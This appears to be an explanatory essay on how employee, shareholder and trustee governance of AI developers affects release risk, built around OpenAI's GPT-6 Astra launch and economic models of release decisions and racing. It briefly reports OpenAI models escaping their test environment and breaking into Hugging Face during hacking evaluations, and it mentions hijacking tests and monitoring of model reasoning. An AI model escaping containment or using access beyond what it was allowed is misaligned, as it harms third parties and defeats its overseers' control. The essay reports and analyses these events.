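# Employee and stakeholder governance of AI developers and its effect on deployment risk

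## What deployment risk is and who decides on a release

AI developers are companies that train AI models and use them in their own work or in products they sell. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are those whose models are among the most capable of the time. Some of these models could harm people who never chose to use them, for instance by helping a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Deployment risk is the chance and size of harm from putting a model into use, whether the company releases it to the public or only runs it in-house.

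Much of that harm would be an externality, meaning that it would fall on people who neither made the decision nor are compensated for the harm. In an ordinary company, managers decide on a release, and shareholders elect the directors who oversee them. Sharing that control with employees or other stakeholders might make releases safer, make them riskier, or change them in ways that have little to do with safety.

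### One release, from finished model to launch

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published enough about it for outsiders to follow the release decision fairly closely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the rules for that decision, and its April 2025 version has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. High models need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development. In computer security, Critical means roughly that a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance.

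In early August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level and that the new safeguards were good enough for a launch.

OpenAI's own staff did much of the testing, which the company describes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In one trial, security experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. Outside groups also tested the model. Irregular, a security company, set it 226 attack problems. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but beat none of the fully hardened targets.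 SecureBio, a nonprofit, looked at biological risks, and the company Gray Swan tried to hijack the model with hostile instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning. It had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model carrying out long tasks by itself.

The outside testers only supplied information. Under the framework, OpenAI judges when a model warrants outside testing, and the testers have no say in whether it launches.

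The Safety Advisory Group, a committee inside OpenAI, reads the test results and the plan for safeguards. It then recommends deployment, more evaluation, or stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership also decides whether to deploy and accepts any remaining risk. It can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

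The two parties that could have stopped Astra's release were the chief executive (or his delegate) and the board. According to the system card, the advisory group made its recommendation and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. These roles may not last, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

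OpenAI had to decide when to release GPT-6 Astra, who would get access and what safeguards to apply. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers to follow within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced security functions for a small group of testers. A group with some influence but no veto could have pressed for changes to any of these choices.

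The disasters OpenAI planned against include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions. If a misjudged release led to one of these, the victims would mostly be people who depend on a power grid or a bank and have never dealt with OpenAI. The company would also face lawsuits and lose customers, but its shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth.

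### Use inside the company

An AI model can cause harm before its developer decides to release it. In July 2026, a set of OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. The set included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. A works council or trustee with an absolute veto over public releases could not have used that veto to prevent the break-in.

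OpenAI added an alignment evaluation for Astra that could block the model's release to staff. It tested whether the model stays within its instructions and limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does. Staff then used the model under restrictions for a period before it became more widely available to them as a coding agent.

The written rules cover only some internal use. The Preparedness Framework covers agents that OpenAI uses only in-house if they are significant and represent a substantial increase in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, applies to internal use "in some cases", where the concern is that a model will get around human oversight. It covers catastrophes, such as a model materially contributing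 to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. Deployment risk, as used here, also includes smaller harms.

### What each group controls

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) is an early survey of nine kinds of actor who can influence how companies build and use AI. Three are inside the company (managers, workers and investors). The other six are business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments.

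Shareholders have less day-to-day power than their legal position suggests. They can elect directors, vote on resolutions that are mostly non-binding, sue, or sell their shares, but they do not approve products. Replacing a board is expensive and rare. The survey cites a count of 205 campaigns by activist investors in 2019, which together won 76 board seats. At Alphabet, Google's parent, the founders hold most of the votes without owning most of the shares, so other investors can do little without them. Anthropic and OpenAI also have unusual arrangements. Anthropic has special share classes, and OpenAI is controlled by a foundation.

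Directors appoint the chief executive, set the company's direction and can overrule management. But most of what they know about the company comes from managers, who write the safety policies, run the reviews, set the schedule and choose what goes into the board's papers. Cihon, Schuett and Baum call managers perhaps the most important actors.

Employees make many of the small decisions about how to design and test a model, and they are often the first to see a bad result. Their influence over large decisions depends on how hard they are to replace, and skilled AI researchers were very hard to replace in 2021. At OpenAI, any employee may request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, apart from highly sensitive material. Employees may also report suspected breaches of the framework, but these rights do not include a vote on the release.

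The survey leaves out people who are affected by AI but cannot influence it, such as future generations, except as part of the general public interest. This is reasonable for a map of influence, but an assessment of deployment risk that did the same would omit the people with the most to lose, who depend on others to speak for them.

### Two ideas of whom directors serve

Directors under shareholder-oriented governance answer to shareholders and try to increase the value of their shares. Stakeholder-oriented governance also requires or allows directors to weigh the interests of employees, users, the public or other affected groups.

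Shareholders' interests and public safety often lead to the same decision. If a dangerous launch would ruin the company, a director who cares only about the share price will delay it. The two conflict when a delay would cost the company revenue but prevent harm to outsiders.

Some companies fit neither description. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission when making decisions about safety and security. The mission is that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, so directors should not, at least formally, consider shareholders' returns or employees' interests in those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors the restructuring, calls this commitment the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general secured.

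"Stakeholder" is also a very broad term. An employee with a large shareholding may want an early launch more than a pension fund does. Employee control and public control are different, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### How an institution could change a release

A board seat, a legal duty or a protected right to speak affects a model's release only by changing who decides, what they know, or what they gain. If the change is large enough, the company may release the model later, to fewer people, with better safeguards, or not at all.

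If OpenAI's staff had elected one director before the Astra launch, that would have changed who decides, but one director cannot overrule a chief executive without the support of other directors. If an engineer had seen a safeguard fail and could tell the Safety and Security Committee without fear for her job, the same people would have made the decision with more information. Pay can also change incentives, and Cihon, Schuett and Baum note that OpenAI has tied compensation to adherence to its charter, which gives staff a financial reason to care about it.

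Even when governance changes a release, the change may not reduce harm. OpenAI's delay of several weeks was useful to the extent that its engineers spent the time on better safeguards. A delay also keeps the model from defenders, who could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers do. Meanwhile, competitors do not wait. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. An institution that makes one company more careful could therefore leave the total risk about the same.

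### Forms of voice

Employee voice means any way employees influence a company's decisions while still working there. The table also includes trusts, through which outsiders can act for the public.

| Form | How it works | What it gives over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Employees or another group choose some directors | Information and a vote; a veto only with a majority or a special rule |
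| Employee shares with votes | Staff vote as shareholders | A vote on directors and resolutions, rarely on a release |
| Works councils | Staff elect a body with legal rights inside the company | Information and consultation; a veto on some workplace matters, not usually on products |
| Unions | Staff bargain together and can threaten to strike | Some information and bargaining pressure; no formal vote or veto |
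| Trusts that act for the public | Trustees with no financial stake hold special powers, as at Anthropic | A vote on who sits on the board; a veto only if the company's charter grants one |
| Petitions | Staff sign a joint demand | Publicity only, inside or outside the company |
| Whistleblowing | An employee reports a danger to the board, a regulator or the press | Information, and publicity if the report becomes public |

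Publicity is sometimes enough to change a company's decision. Cihon, Schuett and Baum report that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video, and Google later left it. Over 1,000 signed a letter against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, which Google later ended. In both cases the press had published a leak first. But the number of signatures did not determine the outcome. Microsoft kept bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract after an open letter from its staff, and Amazon's managers rejected two staff demands, one of them with about 6,000 signatures.

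Five disputes picked as illustrations cannot yield a success rate. They were also about customers and uses of AI, not about whether a new model was safe to release. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2021) notes in its summary of the survey that the paper does not try to evaluate how effective any of the opportunities are.

### Three answers

Some people would leave control of companies to their shareholders and rely on regulation to deal with the harm. Directors with a single goal are easier to hold to account, and a government, unlike a company's board, can bind every developer at once. Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, reported the view that AI's risks will inevitably require public governance, but that leaves the problem of what happens in the years before adequate rules exist.

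Others would give workers or other affected groups formal power. Employees see test results early and may object to things that shareholders would tolerate. The argument is weaker if those employees stand to get rich from the launch, or if the groups at risk are not represented.

The remaining proposal is to give power to trustees who gain nothing from a launch and so can weigh harm to outsiders without a conflict of interest. Someone still has to choose these trustees and keep them informed, and people with no money at stake may have little reason to challenge management.

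### What evidence there is

No study measures the effect of employee governance on AI deployment risk. Such a study would be hard to design because there are few frontier developers, each has its own history and mix of institutions, and the worst harms are too rare to analyze statistically.

The evidence is indirect. Economists have modeled how owners and workers would choose, and the law defines what directors may and must do. Researchers have run experiments in which people make decisions under a profit mandate or a stakeholder mandate. Changes in the law on worker directors have created natural experiments, in which otherwise similar companies ended up with different boards. Researchers have also studied worker voice and harm in other industries. Only the AI developers' own record concerns actual AI releases, and it cannot show how the same company would have decided under different control.

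## Economic models of release under shareholder and stakeholder control

A developer with a finished model can release it now or wait and improve the safeguards. Waiting costs money, since customers pay later and some of them may go to a rival. It should also make an accident less likely, provided that the engineers use the time well. Someone who weighs these two effects will release the model now if:

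*profit gained by not waiting > (chance of an accident now − chance after waiting) × loss if the accident happens*

Most of the disagreement about who should control a company concerns the last term. Decision-makers count only the losses they bear or care about. Two directors could agree on every probability and still vote differently if one counts harm to people outside the company and the other doesn't.

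Limited liability caps shareholders' losses. When a company owes more in damages than it owns, it goes bankrupt, and its victims generally cannot claim the shareholders' homes or savings for the rest. A shareholder therefore loses as much from an accident that barely bankrupts the company as from one that does a hundred times more damage.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a developer is worth $200bn and could delay a launch by three months. The delay would cost $4bn in profit and cut the chance of a major accident from 1% to 0.2%. An accident would wipe out the company's value and do $1,000bn of harm to outsiders.

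Waiting lowers the chance of the accident by 0.8 percentage points. Shareholders would lose $200bn in the accident, so this reduction is worth $1.6bn to them. That is less than the $4bn that waiting costs, so they release. A decision-maker who counts everyone's losses, which total $1,200bn, values the same reduction at $9.6bn and waits.

| Whose losses count | Loss from the accident | Expected loss avoided by waiting | Decision if waiting costs $4bn |
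|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders with limited liability | $200bn | $1.6bn | Release |
| Shareholders who had to pay all damages themselves | $1,200bn | $9.6bn | Wait |
| Everyone | $1,200bn | $9.6bn | Wait |

Shareholders and the public disagree here only because the cost of waiting is between $1.6bn and $9.6bn. At $1bn, even a shareholder who considered only their own returns would wait, and at $15bn, even someone who considered everyone's interests would release. Giving control to people who care about outsiders can therefore change the decision only within that range.

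A more valuable company also has more to lose. If the developer were worth over $500bn and the accident would still destroy all of that value, shareholders alone would choose to wait (0.8% of $500bn is $4bn). But a three-month delay would probably also cost such a company more than $4bn.

The example leaves out the users, who go without the model for three months. If that costs them more than $5.6bn, someone who counts everyone's losses should favor release. The example also assumes that people know the probabilities, which they don't. If the extra testing would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.7%, waiting would avoid $3.6bn of expected harm, and releasing would be right no matter whose losses were counted. A good-faith disagreement about what three more months of testing would achieve can therefore matter as much as a disagreement about whose losses to count.

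If a rival is about to launch a similar model, so that waiting would cost the company $40bn, its shareholders will certainly release. Someone who counts everyone must also count the rival's shareholders, and much of the $40bn may be profit that the rival earns instead. If $36bn merely moves from one company's shareholders to the other's, the total cost of waiting is still $4bn. That is less than the $9.6bn benefit of waiting, so it is still better to wait.

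The rival's launch can also reduce the harm that waiting avoids. A criminal who needs one capable model to attack a bank will use the rival's if the first company holds back. If only a quarter of the original benefit remained, waiting would avoid $2.4bn of expected harm, less than the $4bn it costs. Other accidents come from a company's own systems, as when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in the break-in at Hugging Face. A rival's launch then adds a separate risk, and more care at the first company still avoids as much harm as before.

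### The case for shareholder control

The economist Milton Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and should run the company as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and ethical custom. He acknowledged that it may be hard to tell how well the executive is doing this, but argued that the executive's goal and whom he works for are at least clear.

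Friedman argues that an executive who acts on a "social responsibility" spends other people's money on a public purpose, for example by spending more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify. In effect he taxes shareholders, customers or staff and decides how to use the proceeds, although nobody elected him to do either and running a company does not make him an expert on the problem. In the worked example, a chief executive who waits gives up $4bn to save shareholders an expected $1.6bn, so he spends $2.4bn of their money on protecting strangers. Friedman would ask who authorised this, and why he should spend $2.4bn and not ten times as much.

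*A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (Magill, Quinzii and Rochet, 2015) reports concerns about accountability from two other economists. Jean Tirole objected in 2001 that managers can justify nearly anything by pointing to some stakeholder who benefits. Michael Jensen argued in the same year that managers would spend the company's resources on their favourite causes, at the expense of investors and society. Release decisions are very open to this problem. A chief executive who answers to everyone can defend an early launch because users benefit and a late one because the public is safer, and the board has no agreed standard to hold him to. The incentive to misuse this freedom is clear, but how directors actually use it is an empirical question.

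This approach leaves the protection of victims to the law. Suppose a government charged the developer $8bn for releasing early, which is the expected harm to outsiders (0.8% of $1,000bn). Shareholders would then compare a gain of $4bn with a cost of $9.6bn, and they would wait. The directors would still have a single goal, and the company would not have to change how it elects them. A charge like this, or a simple ban on early release, also works better than a lawsuit after the accident, when the company has nothing left to pay with. If the rival has to pay the charge too, most of the commercial penalty for waiting disappears.

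The difficulty is that the government has to know about the 0.8 percentage points and act in time. Friedman anticipated the complaint that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He rejected it on principle, arguing that people who say this have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way undemocratically.

That reply is persuasive about charitable donations but much less so about accidents. Friedman's ideal is a market in which all cooperation is voluntary and everyone who takes part benefits, but the patients of a hospital that loses power had no part in the transaction. An executive who releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on them without their vote, which resembles unelected taxation at least as much as a delay does. Friedman accepted that people cannot do without politics altogether. His argument is a good reason to want a law, but it gives little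 guidance to an executive who must decide before one exists.

Friedman also noted that people may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as a hospital or a school, and that its manager should then serve that purpose. If the owners of an AI developer have chosen a public mission, a chief executive who gives up profit for it is following Friedman's doctrine.

### Shareholders who care about more than money

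Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree with Friedman that managers should serve shareholders but disagree with him about what shareholders want. People who own shares also pay extra for electric cars and free-range chicken because they care about the effects on others, and presumably they still care about such effects when they invest.

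Friedman's followers can argue that companies should make the money and shareholders should then give it away as they see fit. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, where a shareholder's donation does as much good as the company's, but not where the company can't make the profit without doing the harm. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. A shareholder who worries about mass shootings would do better to stop the sales than to collect the dividend and donate it to a gun-control campaign. The same reasoning applies to a catastrophic AI accident, because no shareholder can use her dividend to undo it.

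In their model a company chooses between a "dirty" action, which earns more profit but does damage *d*, and a "clean" one, which does none. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight λ (lambda) between 0, for someone who cares only about money, and 1, for someone who cares about a stranger's dollar as much as her own. She votes for the clean action if:

*λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / d*

Suppose the dirty action earns $150 and does $60 of damage, while the clean one earns $100. A shareholder votes clean only if her λ is above 50/60, or five-sixths.

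The worked example requires much less altruism. Releasing early gains shareholders $4bn and costs them an expected $1.6bn, for a net profit of $2.4bn. It also does $8bn of expected harm to outsiders. The threshold is 2.4/8, or 0.3, so the company waits if most of the votes belong to people who care about strangers at least a third as much as about themselves. With the rival in the market, the net profit from releasing is $38.4bn and the threshold rises to 4.8, which is higher than the weight anyone in the model gives to strangers.

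Hart and Zingales use what they call "amoral drift" to explain why companies do not already behave this way, even though so many investors have consciences. If everyone expects a company to choose the clean action, its shares are worth less than they would be if it were dirty, and a bidder who cares only about money can offer a price between the two values. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision will almost certainly not settle the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it and takes the better price. The bid can succeed even if most shareholders would have voted against it. A conscientious buyer cannot easily reverse this, because she would have to pay the full price of a dirty company and then bear the whole loss from cleaning it up.

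American takeovers no longer work quite like this. Court decisions have limited offers that pressure shareholders into selling, and "poison pill" defences in effect force a bidder to win a vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift remains, because many boards and fund managers believe (wrongly, in their view) that they have a duty to maximise the share price.

A founder who wants to prevent the drift can keep most of the votes through a special class of shares, write a mission into the charter, appoint a board of like-minded people who choose their own successors, or give a large block of shares to a charitable foundation. Hart and Zingales doubt that courts would enforce a vague mission, and they point out that a board nobody can remove will also protect incompetent managers. They prefer to let shareholders vote on company policy. In a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, they note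 that shareholders have become much more active on environmental and social issues, sometimes pushing for measures that may lower the company's market value.

Shareholder voting would suit release policies better than individual releases. Shareholders could vote to bar the company from launching any model above a set level of danger without outside approval. They could hardly vote on each launch, since they would need to study confidential test results in a few weeks. Even a perfect voting system would protect outsiders only as much as the typical shareholder wants. If the typical shareholder's λ is 0.2, the company in the example releases the model, and the people at risk have no vote on the decision.

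### The case for stakeholder control

Magill, Quinzii and Rochet start from the observation that when a large company fails, its workers and customers suffer as well as its shareholders. A company run only for profit will therefore spend too little on preventing failure.

They illustrate this with a desert town that has one seller of fresh produce. On very hot days the produce spoils unless the seller has good refrigeration. Suppose a day's produce is worth $100 to the townspeople and they pay $60 for it. A spoiled delivery costs the town $100 but costs the seller only $60 in lost sales. He buys refrigeration as though $60 were at stake because he has no reason to count the other $40, not because he is wicked or short-sighted.

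The full model has one large company, its workers, its customers and its shareholders. The company can end up with good or bad technology, and it can spend money to make the good outcome more likely. It is big enough for the outcome to affect the price of its product and the wages it pays. People value money in a simple way that lets an economist add up everyone's gains, and they don't mind risk for its own sake. Leaving out interest, the two ways of choosing how much to spend are:

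- A profit-maximising company spends until the cost of a little more safety equals the *extra profit* from the good outcome.
- The best choice for everyone is to spend until that cost equals the extra profit *plus the extra gains to customers and workers*.

The proof shows that customers and workers together always do better in the good outcome, so the company underinvests. Workers alone do not always do better, because improved technology can reduce demand for their labour, but customers then gain more than workers lose.

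Magill and colleagues think a subsidy for safety spending, which could fix this in principle, would fail in practice because a regulator cannot tell which spending is for safety. Better maintenance, closer quality control and more of the managers' time all look like ordinary business costs from outside. Workers, customers and shareholders know more about what the company is doing. The argument applies well to AI developers, where an outsider would struggle to say how much of an engineer's week went into safeguards. It is also the best objection to the $8bn charge, since a government that cannot see what the company is doing cannot set the charge correctly.

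Magill and colleagues propose instead that the company maximise the combined gains of shareholders, workers and customers. They prove that, with one company in the market, this leads to the right amount of prevention. To answer Tirole and Jensen, they also propose a way to measure these gains. The company would issue tradable employee rights, which entitle the holder to work there at the going wage, and tradable consumer rights, which entitle the holder to buy its product at the going price. If the company became more likely to fail, employee rights would lose value, just as its shares would. Managers would then have one number to maximise, the total value of shares and rights minus the cost of prevention, and rights holders would have votes to make them do so.

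This is ingenious, but the paper acknowledges problems with it. The price of a right reflects its worth to the holder who values it least. An engineer who would be devastated to lose her job counts no more than a colleague who was about to leave anyway, so the total is too low when people value their jobs very differently. Managers also need larger bonuses to pursue a larger goal, which could worsen disputes over their pay and conduct. The paper leaves the problem of making such markets practical to further research.

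The result also weakens when there are several companies. If one fails, its competitors produce more, and its customers and workers can partly make up their losses by going elsewhere. A company that considers only its own stakeholders ignores this, so it overestimates their losses and spends too much on prevention. Magill and colleagues show that giving workers and customers slightly less weight than shareholders leads to a better outcome, under some conditions on how competitors react.

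The overspending occurs because competitors can replace what the failed company was selling, as when an AI model stops working and its customers switch to another. But if a model helps someone shut down a power grid, no competitor can sell the victims a substitute for the lost electricity. The overspending result therefore does not imply that a stakeholder-controlled AI developer would be too careful.

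The model leaves out those victims. Magill and colleagues deliberately limit stakeholders to groups close to the company whose gains can be measured and who could plausibly have a say in running it. Like Friedman, they think governments should deal with harm to people scattered across the economy, through regulation, taxes or subsidies.

In the worked example, a company run on their principles would add the losses of its workers and customers to the $200bn. If those came to $100bn, waiting would avoid 0.8% of $300bn, or $2.4bn, and the company would still release. It would wait only if workers and customers stood to lose more than $300bn between them. Customers also want the product soon, which favours release, and employees may have their own reasons to want a launch. The formal economic case for stakeholder control therefore supports protecting people who deal with the company. It gives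 very little reason to think that workers on the board would protect strangers, unless those workers care about strangers. A public trustee with a duty to outsiders would count the $1,000bn, but this model does not describe such an institution.

### When competitors do not wait

Companies that look after their workers might compete less aggressively with each other. *Stakeholder Capitalism, Corporate Governance and Firm Value* (Allen, Carletti and Marquez, 2009) studies markets with a limited number of competitors and finds that stakeholder-oriented firms charge higher prices and produce less than shareholder-oriented ones. The published version, *Stakeholder Governance, Competition, and Firm Value* (2015), explains that stakeholder-oriented firms try harder to avoid bankruptcy to protect their employees and suppliers. They can be worth more than shareholder-oriented firms when costs are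 more uncertain than demand.

If every frontier developer competed less fiercely, each would lose fewer customers by waiting, and the $40bn penalty in the example might fall back towards $4bn. But these economic models describe prices and output, so applying them to release dates involves guesswork. Fear of bankruptcy can discourage a company from launching an AI model that might ruin it, but can also push it to launch quickly if falling behind would ruin it. The effect also depends on whether all developers change or only one, because a developer that competes less fiercely on its own may lose its customers to the others.

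Hart and Zingales consider a company whose only competitor has already chosen the dirty action. If the company stays clean, its costs are higher, the competitor takes the whole market, and the damage may be greater than if the company had also chosen the dirty action. They ask whether it is acceptable to do something bad that others would do anyway, and leave the question open. But they argue that competition does not always drive out good behaviour, because in a market so competitive that the dirty action earns almost nothing, shareholders give up very little by voting for the clean one. This argument applies less to AI, where the rewards for leading are expected to be enormous.

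In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's own *s*, whatever safety levels the other teams chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

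A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a competitor's safe success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/μ, and winning instead of a competitor is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds *x* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when these effects balance, which happens at:

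*s = μ / (e × n)*

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With μ and enmity (*e*) both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, two teams take no risks, while five still have a 60% chance of disaster. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show how strongly the number of teams and the enmity between them can affect the risk.

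In the model, information about capability makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% when each team knows its own capability, and it is the same when both know each other's. A weak team that knows it is weak takes more risks, as does a leader with a close competitor. Outside stakeholders often ask developers to publish more, and this result suggests that they should be careful about asking for information on capability. The model has no stage at which teams show each other how safe they are, and such disclosure might well reassure them.

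Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens if one company has a cautious board and the others don't. Their set-up allows a simple calculation. Take two teams with full enmity and μ equal to 1, neither knowing anyone's capability, and let one of them commit itself to complete safety:

- If the competitor keeps its safety level at 0.5, the cautious team's chance of winning falls from one-half to one-eighth. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 44%.
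- If the competitor adjusts in its own interest, it *raises* its safety level to about 0.82, because it can now win without taking such large risks. The cautious team wins a third of the time and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%.
- If the competitor never takes any precautions, the cautious team can make matters worse. When it moves from a safety level of 0.5 to complete safety, the chance of disaster rises from about 94% to 100%, because it now has no chance of winning.

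A cautious company does hand the lead to a competitor, but total risk can still fall. The common argument that "if we slow down, someone worse will win" is correct only if the competitor is considerably worse and will stay that way whatever the first company does. People who use this argument to justify an early launch should have to give some evidence about the competitor, because they have an obvious incentive to think badly of it.

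Real competition between AI developers is also less stark than a one-off race. Several developers release models every few months, a company that waits may catch up, and any of them can cause an accident without being in the lead. A cautious developer therefore removes some risk even when it loses, at least the risk of accidents from its own systems. But a company that is always behind may earn less and have less influence over how the industry behaves, which a model of a one-off race can't capture.

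Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity between developers by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Who controls a company could also affect enmity. A trustee whose duty is to the public should be nearly indifferent to which company succeeds, provided that it does so safely, and some shareholders might be too. Hart and Zingales note that investors with diversified portfolios care about the combined value of the companies they own, which can help firms to coordinate but can also help them to exploit a joint monopoly. An investor who owns half of each developer has no reason to fund a race between them. Employees usually have much more at stake in one company, so they may care a great deal which one wins.

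## Economic models of employee interests, voice and exit

Unlike an investor, who can spread money across many companies, an AI researcher usually depends on a single developer for her salary, her reputation and much of her savings. A release can help some of these and endanger others.

An employee's salary gives her a mild reason to be cautious. She will earn about the same whether the model is released in March or June, but she could lose her salary if an accident bankrupts the company. If falling behind a rival would lead to layoffs, however, she also has a reason to want a faster release.

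Owning shares mostly gives an employee a financial reason to favour release. A successful launch raises the value of both her vested shares, which she owns outright, and her unvested equity, which she forfeits if she leaves before a set date. The risk of forfeiture also gives her a reason to keep quiet, because she would lose the unvested equity if a manager fired her for objecting. Stock options let her buy shares later at a price set now, so she gains if the share price rises but loses no more from a collapse than from a modest fall.

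A successful launch looks good on an employee's CV, while preventing an accident rarely brings recognition. But if the model shuts down a hospital, her next employer may hold it against her.

An employee may also be a victim of an accident, but shareholders would be in the same danger, so this is no reason to expect employees to be more careful than shareholders. If an accident did $1,000bn of harm, spread evenly over 330 million Americans, each would lose about $3,000. Cutting the chance of that by 0.8 percentage points is worth $24 to the employee. If the accident would kill her and she values her life at $10m, the same cut is worth $80,000.

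### Employees in the worked example

In the worked example, a developer worth $200bn loses $4bn by waiting three months, and the wait reduces the probability of a ruinous accident by 0.8 percentage points. Its employees hold 10% of the shares and would lose another $20bn in wages and careers after an accident.

Releasing now gains the employees $0.4bn. An accident would cost them $40bn, and waiting avoids an expected loss of $0.32bn. If they considered only their own money, they would release now, but they would be only $0.08bn better off than if they waited. Early release also does $8bn of expected harm to outsiders, so the employees would wait if they gave that harm just over 1% of the weight they give their own losses. The other shareholders gain $3.6bn from releasing now and avoid an expected loss of $1.44bn by waiting, so they would wait only if they gave the harm to outsiders a weight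 of about 27%.

| Who decides | Gain from releasing now | Own loss avoided by waiting | Weight on outsiders needed to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees with 5% of shares | $0.2bn | $0.24bn | None |
| Employees with 10% | $0.4bn | $0.32bn | 1% |
| Employees with 25% | $1bn | $0.56bn | 5.5% |
| Other shareholders, with 90% | $3.6bn | $1.44bn | 27% |
| Employees with 10%, strong rival | $4bn | $0.32bn | 46% |
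| Other shareholders, strong rival | $36bn | $1.44bn | 432% |

Employees who give outsiders a weight of 3% would wait if they owned 10% of the company, but release if they owned 25%. They would also release if a strong rival raised the cost of waiting to $40bn. If they owned less than about 6.7% and faced no such rival, they would wait out of self-interest alone.

Employees with 10% of the shares need little altruism mainly because they get only a tenth of the profit. The $20bn in wages and careers matters less. If rivals hired everyone the day after the accident, the employees would still need a weight of only 3%, as would a pension fund with the same stake and the power to decide.

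These percentages assume that each group feels responsible for all of the harm. If people feel responsible only in proportion to their shares, as in the earlier calculation for shareholders, employees need a weight of 10% and other shareholders need 30%. Employees are still more cautious, but the gap is much smaller.

Nobody knows how much weight real employees give to strangers. It could plausibly be above or below 1%, and few people would be surprised if it were below 46%. We therefore can't use the example to predict how employees would vote, but it suggests that their equity and the competition they face could matter as much as their values.

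### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Albert Hirschman, 1970) described two ways managers discover that something is wrong with their organisation. One is exit, when customers stop buying or members leave. The other is voice, when they complain to the managers, to whoever the managers answer to, or to anybody who will listen.

A chief executive can tell from a resignation that someone is unhappy, but she may not learn why. A complaint can explain the problem in detail, but she can ignore it. The threat of exit makes complaints harder to ignore, because a researcher who could quickly move to a rival has bargaining power. This suggests that a developer will listen most to the staff its rivals most want to hire, and less to those who would forfeit large amounts of unvested equity by leaving.

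Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, thinks AI developers fear employee exit. He argues that public criticism works partly because companies worry that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. This is his opinion, but it fits Hirschman's theory well.

### Staff who can withhold effort

Employees can also stay, say nothing and work half-heartedly. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) showed how this possibility can improve a boss's decisions.

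In one model, a boss chooses between two projects and a subordinate carries out her choice. She has private information about which project would succeed, but she also has a favourite. The subordinate has a favourite too, which may differ from hers. The project succeeds only if it is the right one and he works hard at it, and he is more willing to work hard if he likes the project or believes that she chose it for good reasons.

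Some illustrative numbers show the effect. Suppose that:

- The boss's information is right 80% of the time.
- She gets three and a half times as much satisfaction from the success of her favourite project as from the other, and the subordinate gets twice as much from his.
- The cost of hard work to him varies evenly between nothing and the full satisfaction he would get from his favourite's success.

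If the subordinate is certain to share the boss's preference, the boss orders her favourite project regardless of her information. Her choice is right half the time. The subordinate knows this and works hard half the time, so the project succeeds 25% of the time.

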